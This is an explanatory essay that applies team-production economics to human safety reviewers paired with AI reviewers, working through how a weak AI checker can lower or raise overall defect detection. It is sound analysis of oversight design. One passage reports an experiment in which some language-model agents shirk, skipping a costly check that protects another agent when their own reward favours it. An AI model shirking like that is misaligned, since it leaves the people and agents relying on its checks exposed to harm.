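# Free-riding on AI reviewers: can a weak AI checker end human safety reviewers' effort?

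## What safety reviewers do and what an AI reviewer changes

A safety reviewer is a person who checks someone else's work for defects that could cause harm, and can stop or correct it before the harm happens. Hospitals, accounting firms and software companies rely on them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity in which people monitor the system and intervene when they see a risk. They judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, so by that standard an approval has no value if nobody has checked the work.

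An AI reviewer is an AI system that checks the same work as a human reviewer and reports or acts on what it finds. Adding one gives the human a reason to look less hard, since the AI may catch the problem anyway. If the AI catches few problems and the human stops looking, the review is weaker than it was before the AI was added.

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant with a safety filter, a program that blocks answers such as instructions for making a poison. An engineer rewrites part of the filter to make it faster, and one reviewer has to approve the change before it is released. She has four hundred lines of altered code, a short description and a page of good test results. But the new filter reads only the beginning of a conversation, so a user who starts with a long harmless chat can get a dangerous answer later. The tests missed this defect because they used short conversations. The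 reviewer's name goes on the approval even if she only skims the description, which takes five minutes. To find the defect, she would have to trace how the filter receives its text, think of long conversations and try one, which might take an hour.

Other safety reviewers read test reports on a new model, or conversations that an automatic monitor has flagged. IT Brief UK, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents sent about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts to the company's safety and security staff. Decisions about whole models involve several groups of people. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, internal experts draft a risk report, colleagues search it for gaps and weak methods, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to approve it. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a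 recommendation to the leadership. Outsiders may read the documents as well. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, published a review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Everyone involved in such a process knows that others are reading the same documents, so reviewers were tempted to rely on each other even before AI reviewers were introduced.

### Four ways to add an AI reviewer

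How much a reviewer can rely on the AI depends on when she sees its result and which cases she receives. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, describe most human-AI teams as versions of three workflows: the AI assists a person's decision, a rule combines two judgements, or each case goes to either the person or the machine. In safety review, it helps to divide assistance into reading an AI's findings and signing a draft it wrote, because these are different jobs.

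In the AI-first arrangement, the AI reports before the human looks. The reviewer opens the filter change and finds a comment listing two small problems, or a note that the AI found none. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviews its own code this way: the system examines nearly every change and posts its findings, and a person decides whether to approve the change. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. That figure doesn't separate the AI's comments from people's, so it doesn't show whether the human reviewers read more or less than before.

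A clean report should reassure the reviewer only to the extent that the AI catches defects. Suppose 10 of 100 changes have a serious defect, and the AI catches one defect in ten and never raises a false alarm. It flags one change, and 9 of the remaining 99 are defective, so a clean report lowers the chance that a change has a serious defect from 10% to about 9%.

In a blind double check, neither reviewer sees the other's result until both have finished. The GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used this kind of check. Two people read each mammogram and a third settled disagreements, and none of them could see the AI's opinion. If they decided not to call a woman back and the AI disagreed, senior readers examined the images again. The reviewer of the filter change could also give her verdict without seeing the AI's, and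 the company would then compare the two. She would have no AI finding to rely on, though she would still know that a second check exists.

Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies covering 1.03 million screening examinations and found that readings with AI detected about as many cancers as the usual readings by people alone (ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.96 to 1.07). Most of the studies were simulations on past records. A simulation that combines an AI's score with a radiologist's verdict from years earlier holds human effort fixed, so it cannot show whether radiologists would have made less effort when working with the AI.

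Under the filter arrangement, the reviewer sees only what the AI flags. The safety change would go out automatically unless the AI objected. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement that OpenAI uses for its coding agents, in which a separate AI approves or denies actions that would otherwise wait for the user, and very few of them reach a person. In the screening studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, triage of this general kind cut the number of initial human readings by 44% to 70%. That is a large saving, but even a diligent reviewer never sees a defect that the AI overlooks.

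The AI can also draft the human's report. Our reviewer would receive a drafted assessment stating that the change preserves the filter's behaviour, edit a sentence and sign it. This practice is common in programming. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Of those who answered questions about how they use AI in review, 39% had it generate comments that they edited before posting, and 13% posted AI comments by hand without changing them. Unlike the other arrangements, drafting also makes a detailed, well-argued report much weaker evidence to a manager that its author studied the code.

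Companies mix these arrangements. In the same survey, 93% of developers had seen comments from an AI review bot on changes they were reviewing, and 13% of those asked about their own use of AI used it to decide which changes to look at first.

### Effort and what it costs

Effort here means the time and attention a reviewer gives up to do a check. The models measure it by the chance that she catches a defect if there is one. Skimming the filter change might give her a one in ten chance, and an hour of careful review might give her six in ten.

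Reviewing takes a lot of attention. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes code review as limited by attention and mentally demanding, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as a resource that stays scarce while code gets easier to produce. The median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. In the same survey, 56% agreed that review drained them more than it had before AI-assisted programming, and 24% disagreed. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

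The theory models such observations by assuming that people dislike effort and make it only for what it brings them. Faas and colleagues, following earlier work, list four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control and the intention to do the job properly. The models address only the intention and assume the other three are met. The models use five symbols.

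| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| e | probability that the human catches a defect | 0.6 after a careful hour |
| q | probability that the AI catches it | 0.1 for a weak AI reviewer |
| v | the reviewer's own stake in a catch | 6 |
| k | steepness of the cost of effort | 10 |
| r = v/k | her stake relative to her cost | 0.6 |

The stake v is the value to the reviewer of catching a problem, which may come from her reputation, her conscience or perhaps a bonus. It can be far smaller than the harm a broken filter would do to the public. Some developers whom Newman and colleagues interviewed thought that performance ratings favoured completing more changes, and such ratings do not raise v.

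A simple form for the cost is ke²/2. Under it each further point of detection costs more than the one before, which fits a task where the obvious defects turn up first. For a defective change, a reviewer working alone then gets ve − ke²/2. Raising e slightly brings her v per unit and costs her ke, so she goes on until the two are equal, at e = v/k = r. With a stake of 6 and a steepness of 10 she catches 60% of defects. (If r is 1 or more, she makes full effort, since a probability cannot exceed 1.)

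A weak AI reviewer is one with a low q, however convincing its reports look. Users can easily misjudge q because they see the AI's false alarms but seldom see its misses. Anthropic reports that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, which suggests that the comments were mostly right but doesn't measure how many defects the reviewer missed. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in OpenAI's code reviewer to reduce false alarms, reasoning that people ignore a noisy tool. They also warned that teams might take a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

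Public safety depends on the system detection rate, the share of defects that the human, the AI or both catch. If the two check separately and their misses are unrelated, this rate is 1 − (1 − e)(1 − q), where e is the human's detection rate and q is the AI's. In the example, a weak AI raises the system rate from 0.60 to 0.64 if the reviewer works as hard as before. If she stops checking, it falls to 0.10. Even a small drop in her own rate, from 0.60 to below about 0.56, means the company would catch more defects without the AI. Real systems may catch fewer defects than the formula predicts, because a person and an AI that both trust the same passing tests will miss the same defect.

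An AI that checks separately is a substitute for the reviewer's effort, meaning it makes that effort less valuable. Her extra care matters only for the defects the AI misses, so the gain from raising e drops from v to v(1 − q), or from 6 to 5.4. In the filter arrangement, the AI can instead be a complement, which makes her effort more valuable. If a flag stops a release only when the reviewer confirms it, the system detection rate is q × e, and her care is worth more the more real defects the AI sends her. AI can also change k. In the survey, 79% of those asked used it to understand a change, and a clear explanation of unfamiliar code makes a given level of detection easier, which raises r. The same product may therefore reduce effort in one way and increase it in another.

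Free-riding is knowingly doing less because others' work will produce a shared benefit anyway. A reviewer may know that the AI misses nine defects in ten and still do less, because each defect it catches is worth v to her without any work. This depends on her gaining from a catch whoever makes it. In a blind double check where the company credited her only for her own finds, the AI's catches would bring her nothing, so she would have no such reason to do less. Free-riding differs from overtrust, the belief that the AI catches more than it does, although both can leave the same code unread.

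When several people are involved, each person's best effort depends on what the others do. The engineer who wrote the filter change may test it less because a reviewer will look at it, and the reviewer may read it less closely because she assumes the engineer has tested it. One developer complained to Newman and colleagues that authors now push out an AI agent's work and expect others to be "the checks and balances". An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own, but it may still be bad for everybody. When the AI's q is fixed and there is a single reviewer, the equilibrium is her own best choice.

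### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that a weak AI reviewer can reduce human reviewers' diligence to zero may mean that this happens in some theoretical model, that it happens in ordinary theoretical models, or that real reviewers behave this way.

*Collaborating with GenAI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) proves that, however small the AI's contribution, there exists a game in which adding the AI reduces a worker's equilibrium effort from full to none. One constructed example is enough to prove that such a game exists, but the result leaves open how special the game has to be.

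To show that ordinary models produce the outcome, a theorist has to derive it for a broad class of costs, stakes and ways of combining checks, and then test whether it still holds when the assumptions change slightly. It matters whether the result is effort collapse, meaning a jump from substantial effort to none, or a gradual decline, and how free the employer is to respond. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025), a worker is more tempted to shirk when he thinks it more likely that AI has replaced the colleagues after him. The employer then has to pay him more to sustain his effort, so the weaker incentives raise the wage bill, and effort need not fall.

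Only observation can show what real reviewers do, but workplace records are hard to interpret. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer's approvals without any comment roughly doubled. Some of this may be because reviewers relied on the AI, but their workload had also grown. Late in the period, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so its policy caused part of the drop in human review. Most changes still had a human review, and the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed stable.

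Reviewers may also redirect their attention instead of withdrawing it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of those asked said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. A reviewer who leaves naming errors to the AI and uses the time to think about long conversations becomes more likely to catch the defect that matters.

Researchers can separate these explanations with an experiment that assigns the AI to some reviewers at random, plants known defects in the queue, and counts how many of each kind the humans find on their own. Telling half of the reviewers the true q helps distinguish free-riding from overtrust, because reviewers who believe that the AI misses nine defects in ten and still stop looking are not overestimating it.

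## Holmström's theorem on effort in teams

*Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (Alchian and Demsetz, 1972) illustrates free-riding among colleagues with two men lifting heavy cargo into trucks. Their employer can weigh the total load, but he can't tell from it how much each man contributed. A man who takes it easy gets the full benefit of resting but bears only part of the loss, so he does less than he would alone. Economists use the term team production for joint work in which people can observe the total result but not each person's effort. The temptation to do less when nobody can see it is called moral hazard.

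*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) proved that no way of splitting the earnings solves the problem as long as the team divides everything it produces among its members. The theorem is relevant to AI reviewers because a person and an AI who check the same product also have a joint result, but it predicts less about them than one might expect.

### The model

A team has at least two members. Each member i chooses an effort eᵢ that nobody else sees, and pays a private cost cᵢ(eᵢ), such as tiredness or lost time. Each further unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before. Together the efforts produce an output x, measured in money, which everyone sees. More effort from anyone raises x, and luck does not affect it.

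A sharing rule sets each member's pay, sᵢ(x). Pay can depend on the output x but not on the efforts, and it can be negative, which amounts to a fine. The rule must balance the budget, meaning that the payments add up to x for every x. For example, a partnership might divide all its earnings among the partners.

Effort is efficient when it maximises output minus everyone's costs. The theorem covers teams in which efficiency requires some effort from every member. For such a team, no budget-balanced rule makes efficient effort an equilibrium, because at least one member would gain by doing a little less.

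Suppose four reviewers each check a different part of a company's software. Each reviewer's effort e is the share of defects she catches in her part, and it costs her e²/2. Catching all the defects in one part saves 1 unit of money, so the total saving is the sum of the four efforts. The company sees only this total, and the reviewers divide it equally.

If a reviewer raises her effort slightly, the team gains 1 per unit of added effort, but she receives only a quarter of that. Her marginal cost is e, so she stops at e = 0.25, although the team as a whole would benefit from more effort up to e = 1. In the earlier notation, equal sharing gives her a stake v of 0.25, and with k = 1 her effort is v/k = 0.25.

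| | Equal shares | Efficient effort |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of each reviewer | 0.25 | 1 |
| Total saving | 1 | 4 |
| Total cost of effort | 0.125 | 2 |
| Surplus (saving minus cost) | 0.875 | 2 |

At full effort, each of the four would get a payoff of 0.5 instead of about 0.22. But if the other three worked at full effort, the fourth would still prefer an effort of 0.25. Alchian and Demsetz would not have called this team production, because they used the term only for work whose output is more than the sum of separate contributions. Holmström's theorem requires only that individual efforts stay hidden.

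### Why no sharing rule works

The argument for the theorem is short. At the efficient point, a little more effort from a reviewer must add exactly as much to the team's output as it costs her, since otherwise the team could gain by changing her effort. If this point is also an equilibrium, a little more effort must add exactly as much to her own pay as it costs her. Both can be true only if her pay rises by one unit for each extra unit of output. Since this applies to all four reviewers, total pay would have to rise by four units for each extra unit of output, which is impossible because the team has only one extra unit to share.

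In symbols, efficiency requires ∂x/∂eᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ), and equilibrium requires sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂eᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ). An efficient equilibrium therefore requires sᵢ′(x) = 1 for every member. But a balanced budget requires these slopes to add up to 1, which is impossible if there are two or more members and each slope is 1.

Border (2004), in lecture notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, calls this a "fake proof" because it assumes that pay changes smoothly with output, so that the slope sᵢ′ exists. A rule with a jump has no slope at the jump, and a team might well want such a rule. For instance, the four reviewers could agree to share equally if the saving reaches 4, and otherwise to give everything to the first reviewer. The other three then have a strong reason to work, because they would lose all their pay if the saving fell even slightly short of 4. But the first reviewer can cut her effort a little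 and collect almost 4 instead of 1.

The full proof shows that under every budget-balanced rule, smooth or not, someone can gain by shirking. If the saving falls short of 4 by 0.01, any of the four reviewers could have caused this by lowering her effort from 1 to 0.99, which would have reduced her effort cost by 0.00995. Nobody can tell who did it, so the rule has to deter all four by cutting each one's pay by at least that much, which comes to at least 0.0398 in total. But the team has lost only 0.01, and a balanced budget means that total pay falls by exactly this amount. At least one reviewer therefore loses less pay than she saves in effort, so she shirks. Border completes the proof by letting the shortfall shrink towards zero, which extends the argument to any costs and outputs that fit the model.

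### Too little effort, but not none

The theorem rules out efficient effort but doesn't determine how much effort people will make instead. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) says Holmström proved that, with equal shares, everyone makes minimal effort in the only equilibrium. The four reviewers are a counterexample to that claim, because their only equilibrium is an effort of 0.25 each, and any reviewer who dropped to zero would be worse off.

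Whether effort falls to zero depends on the cost of the first bit of effort. If effort e costs e²/2, the first few minutes of checking cost almost nothing, so even a small share of the benefit makes them worthwhile. If every unit of effort cost 0.5, a reviewer with a quarter share would do nothing, although the team would gain 1 from each unit. Effort can also fall to zero when she must do either the whole job or none of it, since she cannot respond to a smaller share by doing slightly less.

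Larger teams also have weaker incentives. When n reviewers share the team's output equally, each supplies effort of 1/n, which is 0.1 in a team of ten and 0.01 in a team of a hundred. Effort approaches zero gradually as the team grows, with no sudden drop to zero.

### Adding an AI to the team

If the company adds an AI that finds defects worth 0.1 in a part of the software that nobody else checks, the total saving rises by 0.1 and each reviewer's pay by 0.025. An extra unit of a reviewer's own effort still earns her a quarter of a unit, so she keeps her effort at 0.25. She would do the same if the AI contributed 3. In this linear example, the theorem gives no reason to expect people to work less when an AI joins them.

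Effort does change if adding the AI changes the reviewers' shares. If the AI's supplier took a fifth of the total saving and the four reviewers split the rest equally, each reviewer would receive a fifth and lower her effort to 0.2. If the AI replaced one reviewer, the other three would each receive a third and raise their effort to 0.33.

If the shares don't change, a reviewer changes her effort only when the AI changes the value of that effort. In this model, a substitute that checks the same four parts and catches one defect in ten lowers her gain from extra effort by a tenth, so her effort falls slightly, from 0.25 to 0.225. The review still improves, because the reviewers and the AI together catch about 30% of defects, up from 25%.

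In *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, by contrast, the workers' efforts are complements, meaning that each additional worker who makes an effort raises the chance of success by more than the one before. In such a team, an AI that reliably did its part would give the others more reason to do theirs.

These examples treat the AI's contribution as fixed, but AI agents can shirk too. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with a game in which an agent can either collect a small reward of its own or pay a fee to uncover a hazard that threatens another agent. In one version, the other agent followed a script, and Malenfant varied how a team reward of 1 was split between the two. If the agent uncovered the hazard, it received its share of the team reward but paid the fee and gave up its own reward of 0.35, so it came out ahead only if its share exceeded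 0.35 plus the fee.

Three of the five models switched close to this point. Nemotron-3 Ultra uncovered the hazard in none of 405 decisions just below it and in 404 of 405 just above it. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, uncovered the hazard in 98% of the decisions in which doing so lowered its own payoff, though it understood the payoffs perfectly. The game specified a private payoff for each agent, but a company need not give its AI reviewer one. A company that does reward an AI for its own results can create the same problem among its AI reviewers as among its people. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) lists as an open question how firms should organise teams that include AI agents, given this problem.

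### Paying the group for reaching a target

Holmström's own remedy is to have an outsider, whom economists call the principal, pay the team if it reaches a target and keep whatever is left. The company could promise each of the four reviewers a bonus of 0.6 if the total saving reaches 4, and nothing otherwise. Full effort costs a reviewer 0.5, so she gains 0.1 by working as long as the others do. If she slacks at all, she loses the whole bonus. When the team reaches the target, the company pays out 2.4 and keeps 1.6. Holmström concluded that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers have an advantage over partnerships.

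Most safety reviewers already work for such a firm, so the theorem's assumption that the team divides everything doesn't apply to them. The difficulty remains, because a salaried reviewer may have an even smaller stake in the result than a partner with a quarter share.

Target bonuses also have problems. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that after narrowly missing the target, all the members would like to cancel the contract and share what they have made. An outsider entitled to the money would refuse, but he also gains from the failure. In the example, the company would keep all of a saving of 3.99, but only 1.6 of a saving of 4.

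Charging the workers a fixed fee creates a similar conflict. *Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace* (2024) shows that simple linear pay can also produce efficient effort if the firm can charge such a fee. Each of our reviewers would receive the entire saving minus a fee of 3.4, so she would gain a full unit from each unit of effort and work fully. But whenever the saving fell by 1, the company would pay out 4 less and gain 3 overall.

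The target bonus also has a bad equilibrium. If a reviewer expects the other three to do nothing, she should do nothing as well, since she cannot reach the target alone. Equal shares always drew 0.25 from each reviewer, whereas the bonus that can produce full effort can also produce none. (Laboratory tests of group bonuses come later.)

Under this scheme, if an AI saves a fixed 0.1 and the company leaves the target at 4, the reviewers can save 0.1 less between them and still collect the bonus. The company can raise the target to 4.1 if it knows what the AI contributes. If the contribution varies from month to month, a reviewer who slacks a little only slightly lowers the chance of a bonus, so the company may have to offer a much larger one. In safety work, even the total is hard to observe. A quiet year may mean the reviewers caught everything, there were few defects to catch, or the harm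 hasn't appeared yet.

Some schemes balance the budget and still produce efficient effort because they drop one of the theorem's other assumptions. Rasmusen considers team members who dislike risk. If output falls short, the team picks one member by lot, fines her and divides the money among the others. If members dislike risk enough, or the fine is large enough, they will all work. A company would probably have trouble hiring reviewers under this scheme.

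Measuring more than one output is more practical. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that an efficient, budget-balanced rule almost always exists if the number of separate outputs is greater than the total number of effort choices divided by n − 1. For four reviewers with one effort choice each, that threshold is 4/3, so two measures would be enough. The measures would have to respond differently to the four reviewers' work, so that the pattern of a shortfall helps show who caused it.

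### Watching individuals

Alchian and Demsetz proposed that someone specialise in watching the workers. The monitor of a loading crew can see how quickly a man moves to the next piece, how many cigarette breaks he takes and whether the load tilts towards his side. This raises the question of "who will monitor the monitor", and they answered that the monitor should keep whatever is left after paying the others. They still expected some shirking, because monitoring costs money and at some point more of it costs more than it brings in.

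A safety reviewer is herself a monitor, but the company can't pay her in the same way. The harm she prevents would mostly have fallen on the public, so preventing it leaves no profit for her to keep. Her attention is also harder to observe than lifting, because a manager can record how long she had the code open but not whether she was thinking about it.

According to Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, an additional signal helps if and only if it adds information about what the person did beyond what the existing signals provide. Even a noisy signal can meet this condition. In his insurance example, the size of a burglary loss does not, because a householder's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much he takes. The insurer should therefore charge her the same deductible for any burglary, whatever the loss.

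By the same reasoning, a missed defect is some evidence that a reviewer was careless, but the damage the defect later caused may add no further evidence. Her catch rate on planted defects is evidence of her effort because that rate depends directly on how hard she works. A detailed written assessment is also evidence of effort, unless an AI drafted it.

### Pressure from colleagues

Colleagues often know better than a manager who is working. Kandel and Lazear (1992), in *Peer Pressure and Partnerships*, start from the objection that free-riding should cancel the effect of profit sharing in any sizeable firm. They analyse how shame, guilt, norms, empathy and mutual monitoring can restore the incentive to work. In the four-reviewer example, suppose that guilt or disapproval lowers a reviewer's payoff by 0.35 for each unit of effort she withholds. Adding this to her quarter share gives her a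 return of 0.6 per unit, so she raises her effort from 0.25 to 0.6.

Guilt can motivate people even when nobody is watching, but disapproval works only if colleagues notice the slacking and take the trouble to complain. Since everyone benefits when a slacker reforms, each colleague may leave the complaining to someone else. Both pressures may also weaken when an AI replaces a colleague, because few people would feel guilty about leaving work to a program, and the program may not detect slacking or object to it.

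*Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* models a form of pressure that doesn't depend on workers' feelings. Workers act in sequence, and some receive a signal about whether the previous worker made an effort. Because their efforts are complements, a worker who learns that the previous one shirked has less reason to work. The earlier worker knows this and is paid only if the project succeeds, so he has an extra reason not to shirk. An AI that does its part regardless of what happened before it removes that extra reason.

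### When speed is easier to measure than care

Individual rewards work badly when the company can measure only part of the job. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) modelled workers who divide their attention among several tasks, where attending to one makes it harder to attend to the others. A reward for one task then draws attention away from the rest.

With a bonus of $2 for each completed review, the reviewer of the safety filter can spend an hour studying one change carefully and earn $2, or skim twelve changes for five minutes each and earn $24. The bonus makes her work faster and catch less. She would respond this way even if she were the only reviewer and no AI were present, so a fall in careful reading isn't by itself evidence of free-riding.

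Holmström and Milgrom proved that fixed pay can be best in such cases. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes a renovation on time but not his attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best linear contract doesn't reward punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Their proof assumes that people like working up to a point, so they do some work without a reward. Such a reviewer would do some checking even with no stake in the result, whereas a reviewer with the cost ke²/2 would do none.

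In his lecture, Holmström describes two ways to encourage work that is hard to measure. An employer can pay according to the best available measure, however poor, or weaken the rewards for competing tasks. He thinks pressure at BP for measurable success in exploration probably contributed to the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Under such pressure, a slight delay in repairing a backup system can seem almost risk-free.

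Another option is to separate the jobs. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the employer does best to give the easiest-to-measure tasks to one worker and the hardest-to-measure tasks to another, with strong rewards only for the first. A company could pay some reviewers for speed on routine changes and give others a fixed salary to study the safety-critical ones. If an AI takes over the routine checks, the human reviewers are left with the work that is hardest to measure, and the case for paying them by volume weakens further.

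The same model implies that an employer should never make two people jointly responsible for one task. Each would need a reward that depends on an uncertain measure, so the employer would have to compensate two people for the risk when one could do the work. This result assumes that an hour of one person's attention can perfectly replace an hour of another's. But safety teams assign two reviewers to the same change because they expect the second to catch some of what the first missed.

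## Redundant checks as a public good

When two reviewers check the same change, each may work less because the other is there. Engineers trust spare components, which they call redundancy, partly because a part such as a pump doesn't slow down when a spare is added. Economists study the problem by treating safety as a public good, a benefit that everyone in a group enjoys no matter who provided it. When one reviewer catches a broken safety filter, her colleagues benefit without having done the work.

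How much work checkers leave to each other depends on how their efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied to computer systems three cases that the economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed in 1983, and illustrated them with a city's defences. If many builders strengthen one wall, its strength may depend on the sum of their efforts. If attackers climb at the lowest point, safety depends on the lowest effort. If there are several walls and only the highest one counts, safety depends on the highest effort.

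### When efforts add up

In Varian's model, each person gains a value v if the system works, and each unit of effort costs them c. More combined effort makes the system more likely to work, but each addition helps less than the one before.

Suppose that each hour of checking, no matter who does it, halves the share of defects still in the code, so one hour catches 50%, two hours 75% and three hours 87.5%. A reviewer working alone would stop when another minute of checking was no longer worth her time, say after three hours. Her colleague has half as much at stake, so he would stop after two if he worked alone.

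If they work on the same change, she wants the total to reach three hours and he wants it to reach two. If both worked, the total would have to equal both three and two, so the only equilibrium is that she works three hours and he does nothing. In general, anyone who works must have vP′(x₁ + x₂) = c, where P is the chance that the system works and x₁ and x₂ are the two efforts. Two people with different ratios of v to c can't both meet this condition, so the one with the higher ratio does all the work.

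There is still too little checking, because she ignores what her work is worth to him. About 3.6 hours would be best for the two of them together. Varian shows that a fine can correct this if it equals the other people's losses from a failure and falls on whoever can reduce the risk most easily.

The order of work can make detection worse. Suppose the engineer who wrote the change has the three-hour target, and the reviewer, whose target is two hours, can see how much he tested. If he tests nothing, she will do two hours, which gives 75% detection. If he did three hours instead, detection would rise only to 87.5%. With the stake that gives him a three-hour target, he prefers to do nothing, so detection falls by 12.5 points. Varian therefore advises having the person with the lower benefit-cost ratio go first.

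An AI reviewer with a fixed catch rate doesn't respond to anyone else's effort. If it catches one defect in ten, it contributes as much as about nine minutes of human checking on this curve. The reviewer with the three-hour target then checks for about nine minutes less, and together they still catch 87.5% of defects, so adding the AI has no effect on safety.

She stops altogether only if the AI alone meets her target of catching 87.5% of defects. When efforts add up, an AI can end a reviewer's checking only if it catches at least as large a share of defects as she would have caught alone. An AI that catches 10% could therefore stop only someone who would have checked for nine minutes or less and caught no more than 10%.

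### When the weakest part decides

Some jobs have several necessary parts, each handled by a different person. Suppose the chat assistant accepts typed messages and images, and one reviewer checks the text filter while another checks the image filter. Attackers will target the weaker filter, so safety depends on the lower of the two reviewers' efforts, and neither reviewer gains anything by working longer than the other.

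Each person therefore matches the other's hours, up to her own target. Any equal number of hours from zero to the lower target is an equilibrium, so even two conscientious people may both do nothing if each expects the other to do nothing. Varian thinks the equilibrium with the most hours is the likely outcome, since both people prefer it. A legal standard of due care can help them reach it, because anyone who does less than the standard must pay for the other's losses.

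Now suppose the company has only an AI check the image filter, and its work again equals nine minutes of checking. Attackers will get through the image filter however good the text filter is, so the human gains nothing from a tenth minute on the text filter and stops after nine. If she had checked both filters herself, she would have spent two hours on each, rather than three, because each improvement now requires work on both. The weak AI has reduced her work from four hours to nine minutes, and detection from 75% to 10%.

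This is nearly the collapse described in the claim about weak AI reviewers, but it isn't free-riding, because the AI makes her work pointless by doing its own part badly, not by doing her work for her. The damage also depends on the AI being the only check on a necessary part. If the company lets her check the image filter too, she will spend two hours on the text filter and an hour and 51 minutes on the images. Detection then returns to 75%, so the same AI does no harm as an added second check.

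The lowest-effort rule is extreme because extra care on the better part adds nothing. A milder version multiplies the two chances, so the review succeeds with probability e × q. With the cost ke²/2, the human's best effort is rq. If r is 0.8, her best effort is 0.04 when the AI does its part 5% of the time and 0.72 when it does its part 90% of the time.

### When only the best check counts

The highest-effort case fits checks that overlap completely, so that the less thorough one finds nothing new. Varian says that the person with the highest benefit-cost ratio does all the work here too. But the two-reviewer example has another equilibrium. If the colleague does his two hours, the other reviewer gains nothing from her first two hours and would have to work all three to add 12.5 points. That isn't worth it to her, so the colleague, who cares less, does all the work.

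Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta (2013), in *Top guns may not fire*, prove a similar result for groups competing for a prize. At most one member of each group works, and that member need not be the one who values the prize most. Hausken (2002), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Game Theory*, compares systems with parallel components to the game of chicken, in which each player would like the other to give way.

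A weak AI checker can't cause the reviewer's effort to collapse. She ignores it, because a careful three-hour check finds everything the AI finds and much more. But once the AI catches about 62% of defects, she prefers to rely on its result and drops from three hours of checking to none.

### Two independent checks

A person and an AI usually overlap only in part. If their misses are unrelated, the earlier formula for the system detection rate applies, and the reviewer's payoff for a defective change is

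v[1 − (1 − e)(1 − q)] − (k/2)e².

The human reviewer's marginal benefit from effort is v(1 − q) and her marginal cost is ke, so she chooses e = r(1 − q). The system's detection rate is then q + r(1 − q)².

Suppose an AI with q = 0.05 joins a reviewer with r = 0.8, who catches 80% of defects alone. Although she knows exactly how weak the AI is, she lowers her effort to 0.76, and the system rate falls from 0.8 to 0.772.

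Of 1,000 defective changes, the reviewer catches 800 when she works alone. The AI catches 50, but she would have caught 40 of those anyway, so it adds only 10. But with the AI in place, she catches 40 fewer than before, and the AI catches just 2 of those 40, so 38 more get through. The total falls to 800 + 10 − 38, or 772.

| AI catch rate q | Human catch rate e | System detection rate |
|---|---|---|
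| 0 | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.772 |
| 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.748 |
| 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.6875 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.700 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.800 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.908 |

Detection is lowest when the AI catches 37.5% of defects. It returns to 80%, the level without AI, only when the AI catches 75%, so the company would be safer with no AI than with one that catches less than that. But the reviewer's effort never reaches zero unless the AI is perfect. An AI that catches 5% of defects (q = 0.05) reduces her effort by one twentieth.

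Whether a weak AI does harm depends on r. A small q adds about q(1 − r), the defects that only the AI catches, and costs about qr in lost effort. The loss is larger if r is more than 1/2. A reviewer with r = 0.4, who catches 40% of defects alone, would also work 5% less with this AI, but the system rate would rise to 0.411. The weak AI therefore harms good reviewers' work and improves poor reviewers' work. (If r is above 1, the reviewer has effort to spare, and a sufficiently weak AI leaves her at full effort.)

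The reviewer in the first section's example has r = 0.6 and works with an AI that catches one defect in ten. Her optimal effort is 0.54, below the 0.56 needed to keep the system from getting worse, so detection falls from 60% to 58.6%.

The AI raises her payoff in every one of these cases. With v = 8 and k = 10, her payoff rises from 3.2 to about 3.3 when q is 0.05, and to 4.25 when q is 0.375, the value at which the public is least protected. Reviewers who say they like working with an AI may be right about their own jobs, but their approval is not evidence that the system catches more.

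### More people can also catch less

Human reviewers can have the same effect on each other. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models a team whose members independently watch a system for errors. If everyone misses an error, the system crashes and each member receives the same punishment. As the team grows, each member relies more on the others and misses more errors. Cheng asks when this outweighs the benefit of adding another member.

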